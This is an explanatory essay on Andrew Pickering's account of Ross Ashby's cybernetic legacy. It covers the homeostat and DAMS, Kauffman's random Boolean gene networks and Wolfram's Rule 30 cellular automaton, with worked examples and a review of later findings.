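# Andrew Pickering on Ross Ashby's legacy in complexity science: Kauffman's networks and Wolfram's cellular automata

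## Ashby's self-organising machines and what Pickering sees in them

Andrew Pickering, a British sociologist, philosopher and historian of science, holds that some current research on complex systems descends from the work of the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972). Ashby was a leading figure in cybernetics, a field that emerged in the 1940s to study feedback, control and adaptation in machines, animals and organisations. In *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), Pickering traces this descent from Ashby's machines through the architect Christopher Alexander and the biologist Stuart Kauffman to Stephen Wolfram's cellular automata. He argues that this later work continues a cybernetic view of the world as emergent and unpredictable.

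Pickering came to the subject from the history of physics, and was at the University of Exeter when the book appeared. According to ashby.info, the online archive of Ashby's journal and papers, Ashby worked as a psychiatrist at a mental hospital in Hertfordshire from 1930 to 1936 and stayed in psychiatric research until 1960. He wanted to build a machine that adapts to its surroundings as a brain does. His homeostat worked, within limits that he described himself, but its successor, DAMS, did not.

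### The homeostat

Ashby built the homeostat in 1948 and gave its full circuit in *Design for a Brain* (1952). It has four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, and the voltage it picks up depends on how far the magnet has swung from the centre. A valve (vacuum tube) turns that voltage into an output current proportional to the swing. Each unit's current flows to the other three. Each incoming current passes through one component that fixes its direction and another that fixes its strength, then through a coil that pushes the magnet one way or the other.

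Those settings determine whether the machine is stable. With some of them, a swing in one magnet sets off currents that bring it back, and the four magnets resist being pushed aside. With others, the currents amplify the swing, and the magnets move away from the centre faster and faster. When a magnet has swung to about 45 degrees, the output current is large enough to trip a relay, which powers a stepping switch with 25 positions. The switch moves on by one position and puts a new set of directions and strengths into the circuit. If the new circuit is also unstable, the relay stays closed, and the switch moves again two or three seconds later. The search ends when every unit has a circuit that brings its magnet back to the centre, given the circuits of the other three.

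Ashby took the values on the switch from a printed table of random numbers, so each step changed the setting without regard to what had gone wrong. In one trial he reversed a connection in a single unit, and the switch went through three positions that failed before the fourth restored stability. In another he tied two magnets together with a glass fibre so that they had to move as one, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The system became unstable, the switches stepped, and the magnets settled again. This new equilibrium depended on the fibre, and the system became unstable when he removed it.

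Ashby called this property ultrastability, the ability of a system to reach equilibrium by changing its own internal arrangement until one is stable. He explained it by comparison with an automatic pilot. An ordinary automatic pilot, correctly wired to the ailerons, levels an aircraft whenever it rolls. If a mechanic wires it in reverse, it makes every roll worse and never corrects itself. A homeostat wired in reverse would make the roll worse only until the deviation passed the limit. Its switch would then step through settings until one levelled the aircraft, so a mechanic could safely connect it at random.

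### Why a large homeostat would never settle

Four switches with 25 positions each give 25⁴ = 390,625 joint settings. The machine stops at the first stable setting it finds, so the length of the search depends on how common stable settings are. Pickering (2014), in *Islands of Stability*, reports that four fully linked units could settle within a couple of seconds. Given how slowly the switches stepped, however, a search of several steps must have taken closer to ten seconds. For a hundred fully linked units, fifty representing the brain and fifty its world, he reports a search time orders of magnitude longer than the age of the universe. Ashby thought an exact calculation impossible, but he agreed that a homeostat of that size would have, for practical purposes, no chance of settling.

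A simplified case shows where such numbers come from. A system has N parts, and each has a chance p of being right on any trial. If all the parts must be right on the same trial, the average wait is 1/pᴺ trials. If the system can keep each success and go on to the next part, the average wait is N/p. If the parts search independently and at the same time, the wait is only a little longer than for one part. The waits below assume that p is 1/2 and that the system makes one trial a second.

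| How the parts come right | 100 parts | 1,000 parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All on the same trial | 2¹⁰⁰ trials, or about 4 × 10²² years | about 3 × 10²⁹³ years |
| One after another, keeping each success | 200 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Independently, in parallel | about 8 seconds | about 11 seconds |

The example of a thousand parts is Ashby's own. He printed the second wait as eight minutes and the third as half a second, but his formulas give 33 minutes for the second and two seconds for the third. These errors don't affect his argument, which depends on the huge difference between the first wait and the other two.

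If anything, the table is too favourable to the homeostat, because it treats the chance of each part as fixed. In a fully linked machine, every change in one unit alters what counts as a good setting for all the others. As Pickering puts it, even if 99 units found a way to settle, the hundredth would probably set them spinning again. Ashby also used the opposite case, a growing crystal. Billions of molecules will never fall into place all at once, but a crystal that has started to form keeps each molecule that happens to fit, so it grows quickly.

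Human beings take about twenty years to adapt, so Ashby concluded that a brain cannot be one large homeostat in which everything acts on everything else. Pickering states the conclusion more broadly, saying that the elements of the brain and of the world must be sparsely connected, since people come to terms with at least some of their surroundings within a lifetime. He calls this "a genuine and strange ontological discovery".

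Ashby wanted the parts of a brain to be able to affect each other, because otherwise the organism could not act as a whole. His example was a learner driver, who swerves whenever he tries to change gear. A skilled driver can steer and change gear independently, but can still coordinate the two when the road requires it. Ashby looked for this kind of temporary independence in variables that stay constant much of the time and change only when something pushes them past a threshold. He showed that a system of N such variables, with k active on average, is as hard to stabilise as a system of k variables that are always active. Sparseness in this sense means that little is active at once, so a brain could have a great many connections and still be sparse, as long as most of them were quiet at any one time. In Kauffman's random Boolean networks, which are sets of connected on/off elements, the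 wiring itself is sparse.

The argument also supports a weaker conclusion about the world than about the brain. It shows that a creature searching by blind trial could not adapt to a densely connected world in any reasonable time. So either the world is sparsely connected where creatures succeed, or they have a better method than blind trial. A creature that remembered its failures, or could tell a near miss from a bad one, would have better odds than those in the first row of the table.

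### DAMS

The homeostat has no memory of that kind. If it adapts to one environment, then to a second, and then returns to the first, it has to start again, because the second search erased the result of the first. The artificial intelligence pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert complained in their book *Perceptrons* (1969) that one could hardly speak of learning in a machine that "so relentlessly ignores its experience". The cybernetician A. M. Andrew quotes the remark in a review of Pickering's book (Andrew, 2011). The complaint was fair, and Ashby had made the same criticism in 1952. He wrote that a child does not forget two times two by learning two times three. He added that the homeostat does not improve gradually either, since every trial fails completely until one succeeds completely.

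DAMS, short for "dispersive and multistable system", was his attempt to fix both these faults and the slowness. A system is dispersive if different stimuli set different groups of its parts in motion. In the ear, for example, notes of different pitch vibrate different stretches of a membrane in the inner ear and so excite different nerve fibres. A multistable system consists of many small ultrastable systems, joined so that each can disturb its neighbours but can rearrange only itself. In a system with both properties, a new problem ought to disturb one group of parts and leave the rest alone, along with any solutions those parts already embody. Adaptations could then accumulate, as in the second row of the table.

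Ashby sketched the "elementary features of my new machine" in his journal in 1950, in an entry filed under the keyword *Neon*. The finished machine, DAMS, had 100 valves, connected at random, with neon lamps in the circuit. A neon lamp lights and passes current only when the voltage across it reaches a certain level, so the lamps were a cheap way to include parts that stayed inactive below a threshold. In September 1951 Ashby wrote that DAMS should manage the statistics of its environment as well as the exact details, a much harder task than could be expected of the homeostat, his earlier machine with four magnets.

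DAMS never got that far, and the headings in Ashby's index to his notes on it outline what went wrong. He altered the machine to give it more states in which it could come to rest. He dismantled it to make it more uniform, tried various patterns of connection, and looked for a principle that would eliminate circuits that oscillated. He noted that DAMS was "too small to show multistability", the property he had built it to show. He did find habituation in it, as its response to a repeated stimulus died away, but the homeostat could already do that with two units. From March 1953 he neglected DAMS for more than three years.

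When Ashby took it up again in August 1956, he found a problem that more valves might not have solved. A machine that has to get many separate reactions right must correct the wrong ones without upsetting the right ones, which becomes harder as more of them are right. Ashby concluded that such a machine drifts to a fixed fraction of correct reactions and falls back to that fraction if it ever does better. Suppose, for example, that a machine has 100 reactions, and that each correction has a 2 per cent chance of spoiling each reaction that already works. Once 50 reactions work, each correction gains one and on average loses one, so progress stops. Dispersion helps only if it makes the chance of spoiling very small. That requires keeping the groups of parts well apart, and the machine then starts to lose the wholeness that Ashby also wanted.

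Ashby planned a second version, DAMS Mark II, with relays, and thought of inventing a game for it that would "let it show what it is good at". In the late 1950s he wrote in his journal that an "ignoramus" had built DAMS. Pickering judges that the machine did not overcome the homeostat's weaknesses and that Ashby eventually realised this. It is less clear whether Ashby blamed the machine's size, his own engineering or the principle behind it. He complained of all three in his notes, though only a fault in the principle would count against the theory.

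### Ontological theatre

Pickering is less interested in whether these machines were good models of the brain than in the kind of world they illustrate. He uses the term "ontological theatre" for a device or model that stages an ontology, a view of what the world is made of and how it behaves. In a talk he gave shortly after the book came out, *Sketches of Another Future* (2010), he compared the homeostat with an orrery, the clockwork model of the planets. The orrery stages the world of Newtonian astronomy, in which a fixed mechanism turns and anyone who understands it can predict where Mars will be next year. The homeostat stages a world in which things encounter one another without prior knowledge, act, and adjust to the response.

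No unit in Ashby's homeostat has information about what the other units contain. It sends out a current, receives currents in return, and changes its own circuit if the result goes past a set limit. Each unit is a black box to the others, and Pickering adds that opening the box would not help. It would reveal only that the neighbouring unit rearranges itself at random under conditions that nobody controls, which is of no use in reaching an equilibrium. He calls this process performative, as opposed to cognitive, because the units adjust to each other by acting, without any representation of each other.

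This reading draws on a definition by Stafford Beer, who brought cybernetics into management. *The Cybernetic Brain* describes how Beer divided systems into three classes in *Cybernetics and Management* (1959). A window catch and a tossed penny are simple. A computer and a planetary system are complex, but science can in principle know and predict them. Beer gave only three examples of exceedingly complex systems: a country's economy, the brain and the company. Pickering takes the term to cover both systems too complex for anyone ever to understand fully and systems that keep changing, so that knowledge of them goes out of date. Beer wrote that exceedingly complex systems were the subject matter of cybernetics, and Pickering still gave this as his own definition of the field in a 2022 interview.

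This leads Pickering to contrast cybernetics with physics. Physics, as he describes it, assumes that the world has a definite structure and sets out to describe that structure, which makes it a science of the knowable. Cybernetics would then be a science of the unknowable, by which he means a science of getting along with things that one will never fully understand.

The homeostat fits part of this description very well. It adapts without any model of its surroundings, and the glass fibre shows that it can cope with a change its designer never considered. The units' lack of knowledge about each other is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same is true of the wheels of an orrery. The homeostat differs from the orrery in that it arrives at its arrangement by trial, whereas a clockmaker sets the orrery's in advance.

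The machine is unknowable only from the position of a unit inside it. Ashby pointed out that the positions of its four magnets and four switches are enough to determine everything it does next. An outside observer can work out a good deal, as Ashby did when he calculated how search times grow. He could not have reached the conclusion about sparse connection, which Pickering admires so much, by performance alone.

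Ashby also described a narrower aim, which was to copy the living brain, including its failures. He counted it in the homeostat's favour that it failed in some of the situations where animals fail. The larger picture of the world is mostly Pickering's, as he acknowledges. In the 2010 talk he said his understanding of British cybernetics was often not the standard one, even among cyberneticians, and he has since written that he made up his own story of what its founders had in common.

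Ashby and Pickering differ over how far systems tend towards stability. In Pickering's view, the world keeps producing genuine novelty, and any stability in it is local and fragile. Ashby believed that every isolated system whose present state determines its next one goes towards equilibrium. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, calls this an overstatement, since some chaotic systems wander through nearly all the states open to them and never settle. Shalizi's correction favours Pickering's view, but it makes the homeostat an awkward emblem for it, because a homeostat that has found its equilibrium rearranges nothing further until something pushes it past its limit again.

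## From Ashby's networks to Kauffman's random gene networks

Christopher Alexander, who follows Ashby in the line Pickering traces, was an architect who wanted to know why modern buildings suit their users so badly. In *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964) he answered with Ashby's argument about search times, using a hundred light bulbs as the example. Each bulb stands for one way a building can fail and is lit while that failure lasts. Every second, a lit bulb has an even chance of going out, and a dark bulb has an even chance of coming on if any bulb linked to it is lit. Without links, all the bulbs go dark within seconds. If every bulb is linked to every other, the wait is hopelessly long, as it is for a large homeostat. If the bulbs form ten separate groups of ten, the wait is about 2¹⁰ seconds, or 17 minutes.

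Alexander's remedy was to divide a design problem into groups of requirements that affect each other only weakly, and solve the groups one at a time. According to Pickering, this led to the "pattern language" that Alexander and his colleagues published in 1977. Alexander clearly drew on Ashby, but his work is outside the main line from Ashby to Kauffman. Kauffman came to his networks from genetics, and the closest thing to them in Ashby's work is a computer experiment from the 1960s.

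### Walker and Ashby's experiment

Ashby was by then a professor at the University of Illinois. Crayton Walker wrote a doctoral thesis there on large random networks, and he and Ashby published the results in the journal *Kybernetik* in 1966. Their networks had 100 elements, each either on or off. Each element was randomly connected to two others, and at every tick of a clock, a rule determined its next state from their states and its own. Three on/off values can combine in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. All the elements in a network followed the same rule. Walker and Ashby tried every rule with five different sets of connections and ten starting states, for a total of 12,800 runs.

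Such a network must eventually repeat itself, because it has a finite number of states and each state determines the next. Once a state recurs, the network repeats the same cycle forever. Walker and Ashby measured how long the networks took to reach their final cycle and how long that cycle was. The networks did not usually end in very short cycles. Rules that often left an element unchanged made short cycles more likely, while rules that passed on more information from the inputs affected how long the network took to settle into its cycle.

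They also found that rewiring a network under the same rule changed the details of its behaviour but often not its general character. Ashby had argued in *Design for a Brain* that an adaptive system should be put together largely at random, with its details settled only statistically. The finding was some evidence that one could say useful things about a network without knowing its wiring, an idea on which Kauffman's work also depends.

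### Kauffman's model

Kauffman was a medical student interested in how one fertilised egg produces many kinds of cell. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, so a liver cell and a nerve cell must differ in which genes are active. In 1961 the French biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod described genes that regulate other genes. Kevin Kelly recounts in *The Butterfly Sleeps*, a chapter of his book *Out of Control*, that Kauffman filled notebooks with small model genomes instead of studying anatomy. He wanted to know whether genes connected at random would do anything that looked useful.

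In 1967 Kauffman took the question to Warren McCulloch at MIT, one of the founders of the mathematical study of neural networks. In *Behavior of Gene Nets*, Kauffman recalls that over three months they looked for the typical behaviour of networks in which they fixed only the number of genes, N, and the number of genes that regulate each one, K. Each gene in such a random Boolean network gets K randomly chosen inputs and a rule chosen at random from all the possible rules for K inputs, of which there are 16 when K is 2. These stay fixed, so the network then runs deterministically. It differs from Walker and Ashby's networks mainly in that its elements follow a mixture of rules.

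A network of three genes is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that A switches on if B and C are both on, B switches on if A or C is on, and C switches on if A or B is on. All three update together.

| State now (A, B, C) | Next state | Where it ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | 000 | stays at 000 |
| 001 | 010 | alternates between 001 and 010 |
| 010 | 001 | alternates between 001 and 010 |
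| 011 | 111 | 111 |
| 100 | 011 | 111 |
| 101 | 011 | 111 |
| 110 | 011 | 111 |
| 111 | 111 | stays at 111 |

The network has three attractors, which are states or repeating cycles into which it settles: 000, the alternating pair, and 111. An attractor's basin consists of the attractor and all the states that lead to it. The basin of 111 is the largest, with five of the eight states.

Kauffman proposed that a cell type is an attractor of the gene network. On that view this tiny genome has three cell types, all with the same genes and the same rules, but they differ in how easily they change. If one gene flips in the state 111, the network always returns to 111. If one gene flips in 000, the network never returns to 000. Flipping A sends it to 111, and flipping B or C sends it to the alternating pair. So 111 behaves like a fully specialised cell, and 000 like a cell that can still become another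 type.

### What Kauffman found in 1969

Kauffman published his main results in *Metabolic stability and epigenesis in randomly constructed genetic nets* (1969). One set of trials used 400 genes with two inputs each. Such a network has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, about 10¹²⁰. If each state led to another chosen at random, which is roughly what happens when every gene takes input from all the others, a typical cycle would last about 2²⁰⁰ steps, or 10⁶⁰. Kauffman's histogram of cycle lengths stopped at 55 steps, and the most common length was two. As in Ashby's argument about the homeostat, sparse connection cut the times from astronomical to short.

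The cycles were also stable. When Kauffman flipped one element of a two-input network that had settled, it returned to the same cycle about nine times in ten. The corresponding figure for the three-gene example, started from a random state, is five in eight. Walker (1987), in *Stability of Equilibrial States and Limit Cycles in Sparsely Connected, Structurally Complex Boolean Nets*, credits Kauffman with what was apparently the first systematic study of this stability.

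Kauffman then compared his networks with living cells. He thought the number of attractors grew roughly as the square root of the number of genes. Biologists at the time estimated that humans had up to 100,000 genes, which would give about 300 attractors. They counted some 250 types of human cell. Kauffman also compared the length of a cycle with the time a cell takes to divide.

A short calculation shows why two inputs are special. Suppose one element flips. It feeds K others on average, and if the rules are random, each has a 1 in 2 chance of changing as a result, so one difference becomes K/2 after one step. Disturbances die out if K is 1 and spread if K is 3. With K = 2 the network is at the border, which physicists call critical and popular writers call the edge of chaos. *Boolean Dynamics with Random Couplings*, by Aldana, Coppersmith and Kadanoff, describes this as a phase transition,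 which strictly exists only in an infinitely large network. The border moves if the rules favour one answer. If a rule gives "on" with probability p, a changed input changes the output with probability 2p(1 − p), so rules that give the same answer 80 per cent of the time allow about three inputs per gene before disturbances spread.

The summary of the 1969 paper reports great order with "two or three" inputs. But by this calculation, three is already too many for such order if the rules are unbiased. In *Boolean networks*, a note to *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram likewise writes that above two inputs the behaviour quickly approaches that of a random mapping.

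Kauffman later traced the order to a particular kind of rule, which he called canalizing. Under such a rule, at least one input has a value that settles the outcome whatever the other inputs are. "B or C" is canalizing because B alone can switch the gene on, whereas "B or C but not both" is not, because the outcome always depends on both inputs. Of the 16 rules for two inputs, 14 are canalizing, including the two that give the same outcome for all inputs. This explanation fits an early study that Walker cites, in which every element in a network had the same two-input rule. Only the two non-canalizing rules were not very stable under small disturbances.

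The share of canalizing rules falls quickly as inputs are added, to 120 of 256 for three inputs and about 5 per cent for four. Yet virtually all the regulated genes Kauffman knew of when he wrote his recollections appeared to follow canalizing rules. A real genome could therefore have more than two inputs per gene and remain orderly, but its order would depend on its rules as well as its sparse wiring.

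### How the results have held up

Kauffman's numbers have held up less well than his general idea. Hearn (2024), in *Kauffmann's Basic Gene Nets*, reran the trials with 400 genes and got a similar histogram for cycles of up to 55 steps. But nearly 40 of his 200 runs ended in longer cycles, some thousands of steps long, and eight passed his limit of 10,000 steps. He also found only nine cycles of length two, where Kauffman had reported 40. Hearn checked his program against networks with well-known behaviour, but without the original code he could not explain the difference.

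The estimate of the number of attractors was wrong for a clearer reason: Kauffman's sampling method missed attractors with small basins. He started his networks from random states and counted the different cycles they reached. If a basin holds one state in a thousand, a hundred random starts will miss it about nine times in ten. In 2003 Björn Samuelsson and Carl Troein proved that the average number of attractors in two-input networks grows faster than any power of N, so it cannot follow a square root.

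In 2023, Thomas Fink and Forrest Sheldon proved a more exact result for critical networks in which each gene has one input and either copies or reverses it. The average number of attractors grows as (2/√e)ᴺ, so each extra gene multiplies it by about 1.21. This average is a poor guide to a typical network. Only genes on closed loops matter in the long run, because the others follow them. In a typical network of 400 genes, about 25 lie on loops, but rare networks have about half their genes on loops and so many attractors that they dominate the average.

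These proofs undo the match between the number of attractors and the number of human cell types, which was already weaker after geneticists lowered their estimate of human genes to about 20,000. They don't settle whether a cell type is an attractor, because they concern averages over random networks and a real genome is one particular network.

It is also uncertain whether real gene networks are critical. According to *Hip bone is connected to II*, a column in *Physics Today*, Kauffman's argument for critical behaviour is widely accepted as very rough but reasonable, although detailed studies do not support his starting assumption that biological networks look like random ones. In 2018 Bryan Daniels and colleagues, including Kauffman, examined 67 published Boolean models of real regulatory circuits and found all of them close to critical. Kyu Hyong Park and colleagues reached a different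 conclusion in *Models of Cell Processes are Far from the Edge of Chaos* (2023), after following disturbances through 72 models over long periods and finding that most died out. In 2024 Claus Kadelka and colleagues compared more than a hundred models and found more canalizing rules and more stable behaviour than chance would produce.

The first two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Daniels and colleagues measured how far a change spreads in a single step, and a network can be near the border by that measure and still absorb the change later. Overall, the newer work suggests that gene networks are well on the ordered side. But all these studies use models that biologists built to reproduce stable, well-studied behaviour, so the models may make cells look more orderly than they are.

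### Order from a tangle

Kauffman's networks interest Pickering because order appears in them without anyone having put it there. In his review of *The Cybernetic Brain*, A. M. Andrew sums up the reading of Kauffman as "simplicity-from-complexity". Hundreds of elements with random connections and random rules could do almost anything, but they settle into a few simple patterns.

Pickering also uses the networks to qualify his own picture of the world. An observer of the least predictable cellular automata, in which each cell of a row responds to its neighbours, never finds anything stable to rely on, whereas Kauffman's networks fall into basins of attraction and stay there until a disturbance moves them out. He presents this as a technical aside, but it matters to his argument because nobody could adapt to a world with no stable patterns.

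Kauffman's networks, though, lack two of the main features of Ashby's homeostat. Their wiring and rules never change, and they have no environment to adapt to. Cosma Shalizi, in another of his notebooks, *Random Boolean Networks, Nk Networks* (2006), points out that Jacob and Monod's best-known genetic circuit exists to respond to the environment. It makes an enzyme for digesting lactose only when there is lactose and no better food. Kauffman kept the on/off logic but left out the environment. In 1969 he justified this as a first step, arguing that one must understand a system's undriven behaviour before adding outside influences. Shalizi doubts that it was only a first step, since Kauffman's later work also emphasised the internal dynamics of living things.

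So the networks settle but do not adapt. They have the kind of stability that Ashby thought an adaptive system needed among its parts, but they lack the mechanism his machines used to search for it.

### How much Kauffman took from Ashby

The best testimony for a direct link comes from Shalizi's notebook, which lists Ashby as "an inspiration" for Kauffman's 1969 model. Elsewhere Shalizi names *Design for a Brain* as one of the inspirations for Kauffman's book *The Origins of Order* (1993). Shalizi was well placed to know, since he overlapped with Kauffman at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems. Wolfram supports a looser connection, tracing random Boolean networks to several lines of work that came out of cybernetics and naming Kauffman and Walker as the leading figures.

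McCulloch is the person most likely to have passed Ashby's ideas to Kauffman. Husbands and Holland (2012), in *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*, found that Ashby first wrote to McCulloch in 1946 and that the two corresponded fairly regularly and visited each other's laboratories. McCulloch circulated Ashby's work in the United States, had him invited to one of the Macy conferences, where the leading American cyberneticians met, and reviewed *Design for a Brain* very favourably. Kauffman therefore spent three months with a man who knew Ashby's ideas thoroughly, although that doesn't show that they discussed them. In his reply to Ashby's first letter, however, McCulloch had objected to basing a theory of adaptation on equilibrium and preferred to think in terms of continuous activity.

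In his recollections of 1967, Kauffman credits McCulloch and the work on gene regulation, and does not mention Ashby. He presents his gene networks as a parallel to McCulloch's interest in how precise the wiring of a nerve net has to be. According to Hodges (1995), in *Man who turned the lights on*, Kauffman had encountered questions about neural circuits even earlier, from his tutors at Oxford. The idea of a gene network as a logical circuit was also not entirely his or Ashby's, since the Japanese scientist Motoyosi Sugita had published on "molecular automata" in 1963.

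Cybernetics was one of the settings in which Kauffman worked. He published a paper on his networks in the first issue of the *Journal of Cybernetics* in 1971, and its abstract, which Aldrich reproduces, begins with the same words as his 1969 abstract. On this evidence, Ashby was one influence among several. Kauffman took his problem and the on/off gene from molecular biology, and McCulloch helped him turn them into a research programme. Walker and Ashby had studied nearly the same kind of network a year before Kauffman arrived at MIT, but the fact that they came first is weaker evidence of influence than a statement from Kauffman that he started from their work would be.

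### Laws of order and an unknowable world

A strong historical link would not show that Kauffman shared the worldview Pickering finds in cybernetics. For much of his career, Kauffman looked for general laws. In *The Sciences of Complexity and Origins of Order* he describes a common view of evolution as a tinkerer that assembles organisms from whatever is available. If that view were complete, he writes, there could be "no deep theory of order in biology". He wanted such a theory, and in a passage of *The Origins of Order* that Leitl (1997) posted as *Kauffman in a nutshell*, he asks whether complex adaptive systems have "lawful properties" and suggests that they lie on the boundary between order and chaos.

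Kauffman's method came from physics. Jain, in *Attractors of a Random Networked Dynamical System Have Something to Say about Life*, compares it with statistical mechanics, which predicts the behaviour of a gas without tracking its molecules. The method is to consider every system compatible with what is known and calculate the average. Kauffman applied it to gene networks because nobody knew their wiring. A genome might well count as exceedingly complex in Stafford Beer's terms, but Kauffman still set out to find what could be predicted about it. Wolfram complains that this averaging hides the complex behaviour of individual systems, which is the behaviour Pickering values most.

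Kauffman's later work comes much closer to Pickering. In a 2012 paper with Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil, he argued that no laws entail the evolution of life, meaning that nobody could deduce its course from laws and starting conditions. *If, and, If So, How?* describes the kind of science he had in mind. Since Newton, physicists have chosen the relevant variables, written down laws of motion, fixed the boundary conditions and so the full range of possible states, and then calculated the path from a given start. Kauffman holds that this method fails for evolution because nobody can list the possible states in advance. One of his examples is the swim bladder, which lets a fish control its depth. Once fish had swim bladders, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live inside one, though natural selection had not produced the bladder for that purpose. New organisms keep creating new ways to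 live, so the range of possibilities keeps changing.

This claim is stronger than saying that evolution is too complicated to predict, and it resembles Pickering's view that the world keeps producing genuine novelty. A critic could reply that the inability to list the possibilities is a limit on biologists, not a feature of the world, since a swim bladder and the worms living in it are still arrangements of matter that obey physical laws. Even if Kauffman is right, his gene networks are a poor illustration of such a world, because a random Boolean network has fixed variables, fixed laws and exactly 2ᴺ possible states, all known before it starts.

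## Wolfram's cellular automata as Pickering's model of an unpredictable world

Pickering ends the line he traces from Ashby with Stephen Wolfram's work on cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update in steps by the same rule, based only on neighbouring cells. As in Kauffman's networks, the rule never changes. Those networks usually settle into a repeating cycle, but some automata show no sign of settling, and Pickering values them for that.

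Wolfram was a young particle physicist when he took up automata at the start of the 1980s. He concentrated on the simplest kind, a single row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. This allows 256 possible rules, as in Walker and Ashby's networks. Wolfram ran them on a computer to see what they did.

In 1984 Wolfram sorted the results into four classes, largely by looking at the pictures. Under a class 1 rule, almost any starting row soon becomes uniform. Class 2 rules leave separate patches that stay fixed or repeat. Class 3 rules keep producing patterns that look random. Class 4 rules produce a mixture, in which small structures survive, travel along the row and interact in complicated ways. He made these results the basis of *A New Kind of Science* (2002), a book of nearly 1,200 pages arguing that scientists should study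 simple programs as they have long studied equations.

### Rule 30 by hand

Pickering uses Rule 30, from class 3, as his example. Each cell's new value is the old value of its left neighbour XOR (its own old value OR that of its right neighbour). OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ.

| Left, self, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
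| New cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, 00011110, is 30 in binary, which gives the rule its name. Starting from a single 1 in an endless row of 0s, the pattern grows by one cell on each side at every step.

| Step | Row | Centre cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 1 |
| 2 | 11001 | 0 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 1 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 1 |
| 6 | 1100100001001 | 0 |
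| 7 | 110111100111111 | 0 |

The left edge is regular. From step 2 on, the rows begin alternately with 11001 and 11011 forever, because the first five cells of each row depend only on the first five cells of the row before. Once those five repeat, they must keep repeating. The same argument works for any fixed number of cells from either edge, although the repeats can take a very long time to appear. On the left they form visible stripes. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, measured the boundary between the stripes and the disorder over about 100,000 steps. It drifted left from the centre by about a quarter of a cell per step, so the stripes fill roughly three-quarters of the left half.

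This argument does not apply to the centre column, which gets one cell further from both edges at every step. The column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and looks like a series of coin tosses. Its first billion cells contain 500,025,038 ones, which is consistent with a fair coin, and the sequence has not started to repeat.

That doesn't prove that it never will. Wolfram gives the example of a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then stays the same colour for at least a million. In 2019 he offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about Rule 30's centre column:

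- Does it ever become periodic?
- Do 0 and 1 occur equally often in the long run?
- Does finding the nth cell always take at least about n steps of computation?

Most of the progress has been on the first question. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. Her proof runs Rule 30 sideways, which is possible because a cell, its right neighbour and the cell's next state together determine its left neighbour. Two adjacent periodic columns would therefore make every column to their left periodic. But columns far to the left stay at 0 until the pattern reaches them, and then change.

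Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, ruled out the simplest kind of periodic column. He worked out which starting rows would keep the centre cell constant forever and found that all of them except the row of all 0s contain infinitely many 1s. So if the pattern starts from a single 1, no column can end up constant. No one has yet proved that a column cannot end up alternating between 0 and 1.

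Some automata have centre columns that look irregular but follow a simple recipe based on the binary digits of the step number. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a machine generating Rule 30's column this way, reading the lowest digit first, would need at least 8,191 internal states. The recent results do not answer any of the three prize questions, which the website of an amateur project, Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, still listed as open in October 2026.

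### Irreducibility and equivalence

Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without working through every day in between. Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so predicting its behaviour takes at least as long as running every step. Running Rule 30 to find the nth cell of its centre column takes on the order of n² cell updates.

Wolfram expects irreducibility to be common because of his principle of computational equivalence. According to this principle, almost any process that is not obviously simple can carry out computations as sophisticated as any other process. If so, a scientist's brain or computer is no more sophisticated than the automaton the scientist is studying, and provides no general shortcut for predicting what the automaton will do.

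The principle is a conjecture, and its best support comes from Rule 110, a class 4 automaton. Matthew Cook, who worked for Wolfram, proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can. Nobody has proved this for Rule 30. Even a proof that Rule 30 is universal would not confirm the principle, since a universal machine can also run easy computations, whose results someone could find more quickly.

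So Rule 30 may still have a shortcut. The third prize question is about one, and even a proof that the nth cell takes at least n steps would not rule out a method much faster than n². Wolfram draws a comparison with π. Until the 1990s, mathematicians assumed that finding a distant digit of π required computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a way to avoid this, although the work still grows at least in proportion to the digit's position.

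Cosma Shalizi wrote a scathing review of *A New Kind of Science* in 2005. He found many true but commonplace ideas about simple rules and complex results, much dubious speculation, and one important new mathematical result, which was proved by Cook rather than Wolfram. These criticisms damage Wolfram more than Pickering. Pickering's argument requires only that simple rules can produce behaviour people cannot foresee, which Shalizi accepts. It does not depend on who noticed this first or on the principle of equivalence.

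### A mechanism in full view

In his 2010 talk, Pickering called cellular automata the simplest examples he knew of exceedingly complex systems in Stafford Beer's sense. He was struck that a few lines of mathematics could produce "endless unpredictable becoming".

Pickering's 2014 article explains what automata add to the black box, a device whose users see its inputs and outputs but not its inner workings. A black box is a good model of getting along with something one doesn't understand, but it still suggests a hidden mechanism that someone could open and learn to predict. An automaton's mechanism is visible from the start, yet Pickering, who prints a picture of Rule 30, remarks that knowing the rule "helps us not at all" in knowing what comes next. He asks readers to imagine a world built from such automata instead of quarks or clockwork.

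Pickering then admits that this goes too far, because nobody could stabilise a relationship with one of these automata, while people manage to live with computers, weather and each other, at least for a while. So he moves on to the homeostat, which settles into a stable state.

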